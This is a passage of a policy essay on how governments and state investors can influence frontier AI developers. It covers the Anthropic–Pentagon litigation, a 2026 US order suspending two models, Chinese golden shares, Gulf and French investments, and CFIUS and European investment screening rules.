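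OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown and accepted the phrase "any lawful use". After public criticism, it admitted that the deal looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated further limits on intelligence agencies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). Public criticism therefore improved the contract without a court having reviewed it.

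### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's actions in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Government lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The judge also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

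On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the second law, by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The second law covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On that reading, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could also be a supply-chain risk. The majority also found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the ban.

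ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Trump nominated both judges in the majority and an earlier Republican president nominated the dissenter. A Pentagon spokesman said the ruling completely validated the department's position.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges had already filed briefs supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

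Litigation has for now reduced Anthropic's punishment to a ban on Pentagon work. The company can sell to civilian agencies, and defence contractors can use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon. The litigation also put the negotiators' emails and the government's memo on the public record, which may matter more for comparison with the Gulf.

Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that developers will avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. That would be a more direct government influence on safety than any documented for a Gulf investor.

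### The June order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

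The government feared that attackers could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which exposed minor software flaws that rival models could also find. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found the problem and told the White House about it. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for a model that writes secure code.

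The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after more than two weeks of talks. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test new frontier models before release and would assign research teams to the government's concerns (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

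No court ruled on the June order before the government withdrew it. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and had a strong reason to settle. Press coverage and the security executives' letter may have shortened the standoff, but Anthropic's promises probably mattered too.

The order is hard to classify as good or bad for safety. Independent oversight requires somebody who can stop a release, and the US government showed that it could. Anthropic supports such a power if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. But the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the same administration was already fighting the company in court. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the letter whether officials had a sound reason to block the model or wanted to punish a critic.

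Foreign customers had even less protection. A hospital in Abu Dhabi or Paris that relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of an order from a foreign government that local people could not vote out. Gulf officials who want their own models can cite this loss of access as a practical reason to have them.

### China's small shares with special rights

The Chinese state has several ways to influence a private AI company, including through Communist Party organisations inside it. The party's constitution calls for an organisation wherever at least three party members work, and company law requires firms to support the organisation's activities. In state-owned companies, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. Party committees in private firms have weaker formal powers, but their members may include senior managers, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a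 committee is giving advice or orders.

Governments also form ties to AI companies by investing public money in them. China set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in January 2025, and city governments' investment companies have bought shares in the model developer Zhipu. Like Gulf and French officials, the cities want jobs and a local champion.

The most distinctive tool is the special management share, which English-language reports usually call a golden share. The state buys about 1 per cent of a company's main Chinese subsidiary and negotiates extra rights. Weibo, a social media company, has described such a deal in its annual reports to American investors. A state-backed firm paid about 10.7 million yuan, or roughly $1.5 million, for 1 per cent of Weibo's operating subsidiary. The firm gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors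 and to veto some content decisions and some future fundraising.

ByteDance, one of China's leading AI developers, made a similar deal in 2021. A state-backed investor took 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary that holds licences for some of ByteDance's Chinese services. The investor also appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, Wu Shugang, a former internet regulator. ByteDance says the stake has no bearing on its business outside China. The stake does not extend to the parent company, and there is no public evidence that Wu has intervened in an AI model.

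The fund behind the Weibo share has ties to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that must also clear generative AI services before their public release. The state can therefore influence what a company publishes both as its regulator and through its board. It can also exert influence without owning shares. DeepSeek had no known state shareholder when it became famous in early 2025, but in March The Information reported that some of its staff could not travel abroad freely.

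The details of the Weibo deal are public largely because Weibo listed in New York. Outsiders would probably not know if someone held comparable vetoes at G42, which has no such listing.

### Mistral, Bpifrance and MGX

The French state is a minority investor in Mistral through Bpifrance, a public investment bank owned by the state and the Caisse des Dépôts, another public institution. Bpifrance has backed Mistral since the company's first funding round in 2023. Mistral's founders and private investors direct the company, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025, with about 11 per cent. The French armed forces ministry is also a Mistral customer.

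In May 2025 Bpifrance, Mistral, MGX and Nvidia announced a joint venture to build an AI campus near Paris with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. They expected to start building in the second half of 2026 and open the campus in 2028. It is meant to be Europe's largest, but only a little over a quarter the size of the one planned in Abu Dhabi.

MGX poses less risk to data centre users at the campus near Paris than it does in Abu Dhabi, where people close to it also control the land, the power supply and the security services. MGX cannot order French engineers to hand over data, and a French court could hear a dispute. It may still influence prices or expansion through the joint venture, depending on terms that the partners do not appear to have published.

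Abu Dhabi's ties with French AI are growing. EnterpriseAM reported that G42, its subsidiary Analog and the university MBZUAI signed preliminary agreements with AMI Labs during President Macron's visit in October 2026. AMI Labs is a Paris start-up founded by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist.

France also has conflicts of interest. In 2023 its government pushed for lighter European rules on general-purpose models, which would have helped Mistral. Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, publicly argued for the same. France may have been right that strict rules would hurt European developers, but it was regulating a company in which its state bank had invested. French reporters exposed O's shareholding. France also could not set the rules alone, and the European Parliament, which wanted stricter ones, secured some requirements for these models.

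### A public owner with a parliament

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which has a perfect transparency score, owns about 1.5 per cent of the shares in the world's listed companies, close to MGX's share of Anthropic. Its large holdings in Nvidia, Microsoft and other AI companies make it a useful comparison for what happens when the public objects to a state investment.

In August 2025 the newspaper Aftenposten reported that Norway's sovereign wealth fund owned part of an Israeli company that maintained fighter-jet engines. The government ordered a review, and the fund sold its shares in 11 Israeli companies within days. Critics then asked whether the fund's ethics rules would also require it to sell its shares in American technology companies that supplied Israel. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that this could force the fund to divest from some of the world's largest companies.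 In November, parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules.

Norway arguably weakened its standards to protect its returns, so public accountability did not guarantee the most ethical decision. But a newspaper could check the holdings, ministers had to defend them, and parliament changed the rules in a public vote.

### Does ownership or the type of regime matter more?

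The type of regime explains the risk in these cases better than state ownership does. The US government owned no part of Anthropic, but the company was still at risk from it. Norway and Abu Dhabi both own very large funds, but Norwegians know a fair amount about theirs, and only Norway's public can question and replace the people in charge. China can put pressure on a developer whether or not it holds shares.

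Regime type is still a crude measure. The United States is a democracy, but its president punished Anthropic, which an arm of his own government had cleared for top-secret work. Anthropic won in one court and lost in another, and no court ruled on the June order. Specific institutions helped the company, including judges the president could not dismiss and rivals' employees who could support it openly. A democracy can let those institutions weaken, and a monarchy could create some of them. Abu Dhabi has partly done so with its commercial courts in ADGM, although those courts do not supervise the security services.

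Ownership also lets a state get what it wants quietly. If a G42 manager refused to let an Emirati agency use a model for mass surveillance, the agency could raise the matter with G42's chairman, who is the national security adviser, instead of resorting to a public ultimatum or a supply-chain law. The disagreement might then end in a meeting with no public record. There is no evidence that this has happened. The American dispute, by contrast, became visible largely because the Pentagon and Anthropic had different owners and different interests.

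Litigation and reporting expose more abuses in the United States than in the UAE, so a count of known scandals would make the United States look worse. The absence of a known Emirati case like Anthropic's is therefore weak evidence that Emirati companies are free to refuse.

China also combines state ownership with authoritarian rule, but three other features are more distinctive of the Gulf. Members of ruling families chair the companies and funds, whereas China relies more on party bodies and appointed officials. Gulf funds hold shares in several competing American frontier developers, and Chinese state funds are not known to do so. The Gulf also depends on American chips, which gives the US government influence over G42 and Humain that it lacks over a Chinese developer that uses domestic chips.

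### The charge of a double standard

A Gulf official could reasonably object to being singled out. The US government acquired part of Intel after the US president attacked the company's chief executive, and it cut foreigners off from two AI models without publishing its evidence. The president's family also sold 49 per cent of World Liberty to a company backed by Tahnoon. The US government has caused a frontier model to be switched off, which no Gulf government is known to have done. Western criticism can also serve commercial interests, since American companies compete with G42 for customers.

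Much of this is correct, and it is a good reason to ask the same questions of every state: who can refuse the government's request, whether that person can keep their job afterwards, and whether the public would find out. The United States did badly by these tests in 2026, though Anthropic refused, its leaders kept their jobs, and the public learned a great deal. Voters also gave the opposition control of Congress that November. Criticism of the Gulf would be a double standard if critics were ignoring comparable protections at G42, but nobody has shown that G42 has them.

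This answer is weaker for people outside the United States. Americans' ability to vote does little to help an Emirati company that loses access to an American model. The company may have more influence over a supplier in Abu Dhabi, even one without independent oversight. One consideration for a foreign customer choosing between American and Gulf AI is that the US government has already interrupted service, while a Gulf government's interventions might never become public.

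## Legal and contractual limits on a state investor's influence

The US government can review a foreign state's purchase of shares in an American company, attach conditions to it or force the buyer to sell. CFIUS, the committee that carries out these reviews, is the strongest legal check on Gulf investment in AI developers. Its rules, like comparable ones in Europe and Britain, mostly concern votes, board seats and technical secrets, so an investor can comply with all of them and still have influence through future funding or a data-centre contract.

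### What CFIUS can review

The committee can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. eCFR's *Control*, the federal regulation on the term, defines it as the power to decide important matters, such as selling the main assets or dismissing senior managers, even if the investor never uses that power. An investor's rights matter more than the size of its stake. In the regulation's examples, a shareholder with 7 per cent and the right to end the company's significant contracts has control, while one with 13 per cent and one of seven board seats does not if its other rights are only standard protections for minority shareholders. MGX has 15 per cent of TikTok's American business and one of seven board seats, which looks much like the second example.

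The committee also considers whether several investors belong to the same state. It could therefore look at shares held by MGX, Mubadala and ADIA together.

Since 2020 CFIUS has also been able to review some smaller stakes in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. According to FindLaw's *Covered investment*, a stake of any size counts if it brings access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in decisions about that technology, infrastructure or data. A frontier AI developer probably qualifies through its data alone, since millions of people tell chatbots about their health. Its models count as critical technology only if export rules control them.

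The exclusions from CFIUS's rules on control transactions are wide. CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions* reproduces the rule that a holding of 10 per cent or less is not a control transaction if the investor's only purpose is passive investment. These rules also give CFIUS no power over a foreign company that builds a new American factory, or one that signs a long-term contract to buy the entire annual output of an American manufacturer, which in the regulation's example makes armoured personnel carriers.

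The rules also exclude some information. Telling an investor that a prototype is finished doesn't count as sharing technical information, according to an example in FindLaw's *Material nonpublic technical information*. Ordinary financial results don't count either, so MGX's directors could discuss revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI without bringing MGX's shares under review. A foreign state can also invest in an American-run venture fund that buys AI shares. Its indirect stake can fall outside the rules if it gets no technical information and no say in the developer's decisions.

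### When an investor has to file

Buyers often file with CFIUS even when they don't have to, because a forced sale years later could be expensive. Mondaq's *Observations On The CFIUS Known Investor Program* explains that the committee's power to call in a deal for review never expires.

The parties to a deal must file a declaration when a foreign investor acquires at least 25 per cent of the votes in a sensitive US business and a single foreign state holds at least 49 per cent of the votes in that investor. They must file it 30 days before they complete the deal, according to eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*.

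Under eCFR's *Substantial interest*, a majority stake counts as 100 per cent when a government's indirect share of a company is calculated. Suppose a government owns 75 per cent of company B, which owns 51 per cent of company A, and A wants 30 per cent of a sensitive US business. Multiplying the stakes, as one would to trace profits, gives the government about 38 per cent of A. But the rule counts B's stake as 100 per cent, so the government's share is 75 per cent and A must file. If B owned only 49 per cent of A, the government's share would be 36.75 per cent, and A would not have to file on this ground. By the same method, Humain counts as wholly state-owned because PIF owns 51 per cent of it.

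No Gulf investor holds close to 25 per cent of a frontier developer. Aryam, the company that bought 49 per cent of World Liberty, did exceed that threshold. Whether it had to file depends partly on who held the votes in Aryam. The test is based on votes held by a government, so if Sheikh Tahnoon owned Aryam personally, his job as national security adviser would probably not have triggered the filing requirement.

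A second filing duty applies to critical technology that the buyer would need US permission to import. It covers investors who gain control or one of the rights that bring a smaller stake under review, and it has no 25 per cent threshold. The duty does not apply if the technology and the buyer qualify for certain export-licence exceptions, one of which is for close US partners. The UAE's new export status of July 2026 may make G42 eligible for that exception, in which case G42 could take a board seat at some American technology companies without having to tell CFIUS first.

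### Fewer conditions and a planned fast track

CFIUS can clear a risky deal under a mitigation agreement, in which the buyer accepts conditions such as keeping its staff away from certain data. It reached 15 of these agreements in 2025, about 7 per cent of the full notices it received, down from 23 per cent in 2022, according to The National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. Site visits to check on agreements fell from 79 to 40, or about one visit for every six of the 234 agreements still open.

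The committee has not become more lenient in every respect. It cleared 66 per cent of short-form filings in 2025, down from 78 per cent, and asked for a full notice in about a quarter of cases. Government shutdowns also interrupted its work for more than 120 days. But the Trump administration wants fewer open-ended conditions, and the figures fit that policy.

It is also preparing a fast track called the Known Investor Program. Investors would answer a long questionnaire before they had a deal to file, so that CFIUS could review their later deals faster. Under the February 2026 proposal, a fund would need at least three filings in the previous three years, a clean record and no significant ties to "adversary countries", according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS "Known Investor" Program*. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment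 next year, official says* that the programme was still a pilot in September and that an official expected it to start in 2027.

Gulf funds have asked for something like this. PIF's governor said in 2025 that the fund could invest much more in the United States if the restrictions were lifted (Martin, 2026, *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals*). In 2023, Aramco's venture capital arm had to give up a stake in an AI chip start-up backed by Sam Altman. Mondaq's *Annual Report Shows CFIUS Remains Busy In 2025* reports that Emirati investors submitted 18 notices that year, behind only China and Japan, so they should easily meet the requirement for frequent filings.

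CFIUS says the fast track leaves its legal powers unchanged and does not guarantee approval. The process could improve scrutiny, because a thorough questionnaire might establish who directs a fund like MGX before any deal is under time pressure. But the answers will be confidential, and the published criteria mainly concern a fund's distance from China, which is weak evidence of its independence from its own ruler.

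### Cerebras and its Abu Dhabi customers

The best-documented CFIUS review of a Gulf AI company's investment involved Cerebras, a Californian chipmaker. Cerebras depended for years on one buyer, G42. In 2023 G42 supplied 83 per cent of its revenue, or $65.1 million, according to The Deep Dive (2025).

G42 also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares. The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS of the purchase, then changed the shares to non-voting ones and argued that the deal no longer needed review. In September 2024, the month Cerebras applied to list on the stock market, they asked to withdraw the notice. CFIUS did not immediately drop the matter, and the listing was still on hold in March 2025, according to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025). The concern was again G42's ties to China.

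On 31 March 2025 Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS (Bloomberg Law, *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO*, 2025). It withdrew its application to list in October 2025 and filed a new one in April 2026 (Renaissance Capital, 2026). The shares began trading on 14 May 2026 and rose almost 70 per cent that day (Garfinkle, *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO*, 2026). The CFIUS review explains only part of the 20 months between the first application and the listing, because more than a year of that time came after clearance.

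G42 had planned to buy voting shares in Cerebras, but by December 2025 it no longer appeared on the company's list of investors, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). On a narrow view, the safeguard had worked completely.

Cerebras's sales hardly reflected the change. In 2025 MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, supplied 62 per cent of its revenue and G42 another 24 per cent, according to Quartr's *Registration filing*. Their combined 86 per cent was slightly more than G42's share alone in 2023, when Cerebras's revenue was less than a sixth as large. If both customers had delayed their orders for six months, Cerebras would have lost about $220 million in sales. It could have survived on its $1.3 billion in cash and securities, but few managers would ignore a request from customers that large.

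Voting rights would give G42 little power over Cerebras. According to the company's registration statement (Cerebras, 2026), holders of its Class B shares, which carry 20 votes each, would have about 99.2 per cent of the votes after the listing. Its non-voting Class N shares can convert into ordinary Class A shares with one vote each, but even a large block of converted shares would carry only a small fraction of the votes.

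Cerebras's dependence on its two Abu Dhabi customers may shrink now that it has multi-year contracts with OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. G42 also depended on Cerebras, because it had few other sources of advanced American chips. There is no public evidence that either customer used its position to obtain anything improper. But CFIUS could not have reviewed the orders as it reviewed the shares, because a large purchase contract does not by itself give a customer control.

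### Promises to stay passive

A passivity commitment is an investor's promise not to use its stake to influence the company. CFIUS accepts the idea in principle. In one of its examples, an investor with a 20 per cent stake does not have control because it has signed an irrevocable agreement not to control the company.

The most detailed recent commitments are those the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, required in August 2026 for World Liberty's planned trust bank. According to *Trump ailesinin kripto bankasının arkasında Abu Dabi Şeyhi var*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, one signatory was StringZ Holding RSC, the company behind Tahnoon's 49 per cent stake in the bank's parent. RSC matches the initials of Abu Dhabi's "restricted scope company", the form that keeps shareholders' details off the public register.

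The signatories promised not to seek board seats, propose directors, collect other shareholders' votes, try to influence management or use confidential information. Ledger Insights reported that they must also hand management the votes on any holding above 9.9 per cent. If that covers only the part of a holding above 9.9 per cent, StringZ gives up the votes on 39.1 percentage points of its 49 per cent stake. If the Trump family's entity, which also signed, holds 38 per cent, as it does in World Liberty, management would then cast about two-thirds of the votes.

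The reported terms go further than non-voting shares because they also prohibit private pressure. But they transfer power to managers led by Zach Witkoff, who co-founded World Liberty and sat on its board beside two G42 executives. Managers with such business ties may favor the investor without being told to. The reported terms also do not cover other companies linked to the investor. MGX became an important customer of World Liberty when it used $2 billion of the company's stablecoin, and a promise by StringZ about its shares would not prevent another deal like that.

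The regulator would have to notice a breach, which would be difficult if it happened in a phone call between business partners, since calls leave little trace. The regulator says career staff approved the application and addressed possible conflicts of interest, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Admin Grants Bank Charter to WLFI*. However, President Trump appointed the regulator's head, who declined in February to tell a Senate hearing whether the application had named the Emirati shareholder. The public part of the application named only the parent company, according to a letter published by Senator Reed's office (2026).

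Still, the regulator published the promises with its decision, so outsiders can read what StringZ agreed not to do. No such promises are public for any Gulf fund's investment in OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Disclosure of shares and foreign agents

In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a class of a listed company's voting shares must normally report the holding to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An investor that wants to influence the company must file within five business days and state its plans, while a passive investor can use a shorter form. Investors acting as a group must add their shares together.

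The 5 per cent disclosure rule does little to reveal state holdings in frontier developers. At Anthropic's first-day price, a 5 per cent stake would have cost about $88 billion. OpenAI has not listed, so the rule doesn't apply to it. The quarterly reports that large managers file can show much smaller positions, but they list only shares and leave out promises and contracts.

Private companies disclose even less. In August 2026 the US Treasury made permanent its decision to stop collecting the names of American companies' real owners, according to *Implications of the National Trust Bank Charter for World Liberty Trust Co* (Schleifer, 2026). The register was confidential, so the public has lost little, but investigators have lost a quick way to find out who really owns a Delaware company like Aryam's.

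The Foreign Agents Registration Act regulates agents' work rather than share ownership. Someone who does political work, publicity or lobbying in the United States at the direction of a foreign government or company may have to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts, publicity material and records of payments. PIF's American publicist filed its material under this Act.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act exempts ordinary commerce and some lobbying. If a Gulf fund asked an AI developer to change a product, the request would usually be private business. If the developer then lobbied Washington for more chip exports to the Gulf, it could truthfully say it wanted the exports for itself. In February 2025 the attorney general limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, so a borderline case now carries less risk of prosecution.

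### Screening in Europe and Britain

Individual European Union countries screen foreign investments under a common 2019 framework, which lets them consider whether a foreign government controls the buyer. The framework covers investments that create a lasting link with a company, not small financial holdings. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen investments in the most sensitive areas, including some AI.

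Whether a foreign investor needs government approval usually depends on national thresholds. In France, an investor from outside the EU generally needs approval to hold more than 25 per cent of the votes in a sensitive unlisted company, or 10 per cent if the company is listed. A Gulf fund could therefore buy a few per cent of Mistral without approval. MGX's data-centre venture with Mistral might need a separate assessment, depending on who controls it.

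The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation also allows the European Commission to examine whether government support distorts competition in a large takeover. In 2024 the Commission approved the purchase of a European telecoms business by e&, the Emirati company that later sold its stake in Khazna, but only after e& gave up an unlimited state guarantee. Few regulators have changed a Gulf state's relationship with its own company so directly. The regulation concerns unfair competition, though, and a small investment in an AI developer would not trigger a takeover review.

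Britain requires buyers to notify the government when they take a stake of more than 25 per cent in a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including some kinds of AI. A deal completed without the required approval is void. Ministers can also review a smaller deal, generally for up to five years afterwards, if it gives the buyer "material influence" over the company's policy. This flexible test is better suited to catching soft power than a fixed percentage, but it would still be hard to apply to an investor with 1 per cent and no special rights.

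### A $2 billion offer, test by test

Suppose a Gulf sovereign wealth fund offers to buy 0.2 per cent of the shares in a listed American AI developer for $2 billion. The fund wants no board seat or technical information. At the same time, a state-owned company from the same country agrees to host a 500-megawatt data centre for the developer for ten years.

| Test | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
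| CFIUS, control | Power to decide important matters | Not met |
| CFIUS, smaller stakes | Board seat, technical information or a say in decisions | Not met if the contract brings none of these |
| CFIUS, mandatory filing | 25% of votes, or certain rights over controlled technology | Not met |
| US share disclosure | More than 5% of a voting class | Not met |
| Foreign-agent registration | Political work in the US for a foreign principal | Not met unless somebody lobbies |
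| EU and French screening | A lasting link or a national voting threshold | Not met |
| UK screening | More than 25%, or material influence | Almost certainly not met |
| US export controls | Advanced chips going abroad | Apply to the chips, not the shares |

The hosting contract could affect the second test if it gave the fund confidential technical details. It might also cast doubt on whether the fund is purely passive. But losing the exemption for passive investors would not by itself give CFIUS jurisdiction, because the fund would still have neither control nor any of the rights that bring small stakes under review.

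Three years later, the host government learns that the developer plans to publish a safety report. According to the report, attackers can trick the model used by the country's ministries into leaking files. Officials ask the developer to delay publication and mention that the data centre's next permit is taking longer than expected.

The fund can't take back its $2 billion, and selling 0.2 per cent of the shares would hardly move the price. Losing the data centre would hurt the developer more. If it provides 5 per cent of the computing behind $100 billion in annual revenue, its loss could cost up to $5 billion a year. Replacing that capacity might take 18 months and cost $7.5 billion in lost sales, nearly four times the investment. The developer could still refuse a request, perhaps because it has spare capacity or a contract that penalises the host. Either way, the request would not have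 to become public.

No test in the table considers the shares and the contract together. There is a case for leaving it that way, because most similar offers would be harmless and CFIUS, which handled 347 transactions in 2025, could not investigate every small investment by a company's customer or supplier. But the government would have no particular reason to learn about the combination until something went wrong.

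### Possible remedies

American banking law already considers an investor's shares and business dealings together. Under a 2020 rule, the Federal Reserve presumes that an investor controls a bank if the investor holds at least 5 per cent of the votes and accounts for at least 10 per cent of the bank's revenue or spending. A similar rule for AI companies would need a much lower voting threshold, or none, to cover the $2 billion offer. It would then also cover Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which invest in developers and sell them computing. Covering them may be sensible, but it would give the rule powerful opponents.

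A less burdensome option would be a law requiring every frontier developer to disclose the size of each state-linked shareholding, however small, and any large contract involving a company that the same state directs. Kingdom Holding had to report its SpaceX stake to two decimal places without any obvious harm to either company. The law would have to cover whoever directs the investor, because otherwise a ruler's relative could avoid disclosure by investing through a private vehicle. Tracing shares held through funds would take work, and some investors would go elsewhere to keep their holdings secret. Reporters could use the list of shareholders to decide whom to ask about, but they would not learn from it what an investor had requested.

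Publishing side letters would fill part of that gap. The developer would release any agreement giving a state investor special information, a veto or favourable business terms, with prices removed where necessary. It could also require state investors to sign a passivity commitment like StringZ's, and publish it. Companies would object that competitors could learn from the terms. An investor could also switch to an unwritten understanding, but a manager who knowingly left it out of a required disclosure would be taking a legal risk.

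Britain set a precedent for ownership caps after an Abu Dhabi-backed group tried to buy the Telegraph. It banned foreign states from controlling newspapers and later allowed them passive stakes of up to 15 per cent. A 15 per cent cap would not affect any known Gulf holding in a frontier AI developer. A limit on state investors' share of a single funding round would be more relevant, since UAE funds discussed supplying a large part of OpenAI's latest round. But it could delay a round or push the developer towards private investors with worse conditions, and it would not cover hosting contracts.

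Recusal rules would separate the people who raise money from those who answer a state's requests. This is difficult at an AI developer because the chief executive usually does both. Independent directors could decide on requests from investor states, though they would need their own technical staff to judge a safety question. Congress would have to extend conflict-of-interest rules to the US president, and that change would probably face a constitutional challenge. Democratic senators have proposed a narrower bill to restrict bank ownership by presidents and their families.

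The remaining proposal would make outside safety audits a condition of receiving American chips. The Commerce Department could require G42 and Humain to accept an auditor they cannot choose or dismiss. The auditor would check who can reach customers' data, how the company handles government requests and whether anyone has altered a model for official users, and would publish a summary. G42 has already promised annual external audits of its safety framework, so part of the requirement would only enforce that promise.

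Before the April 2027 deadline for renewing G42's licence-free status, the Commerce Department could ask for audits by US-approved inspectors as a condition of renewal. The UAE could fairly object that American developers do not face the same condition and that the inspectors might collect intelligence. An auditor from a third country would ease the concern about spying, although the UAE would still have to let a foreigner examine systems its ministries use. The department might also hesitate to cut off G42's chips after a failed audit, because that would hurt OpenAI, G42's main tenant.
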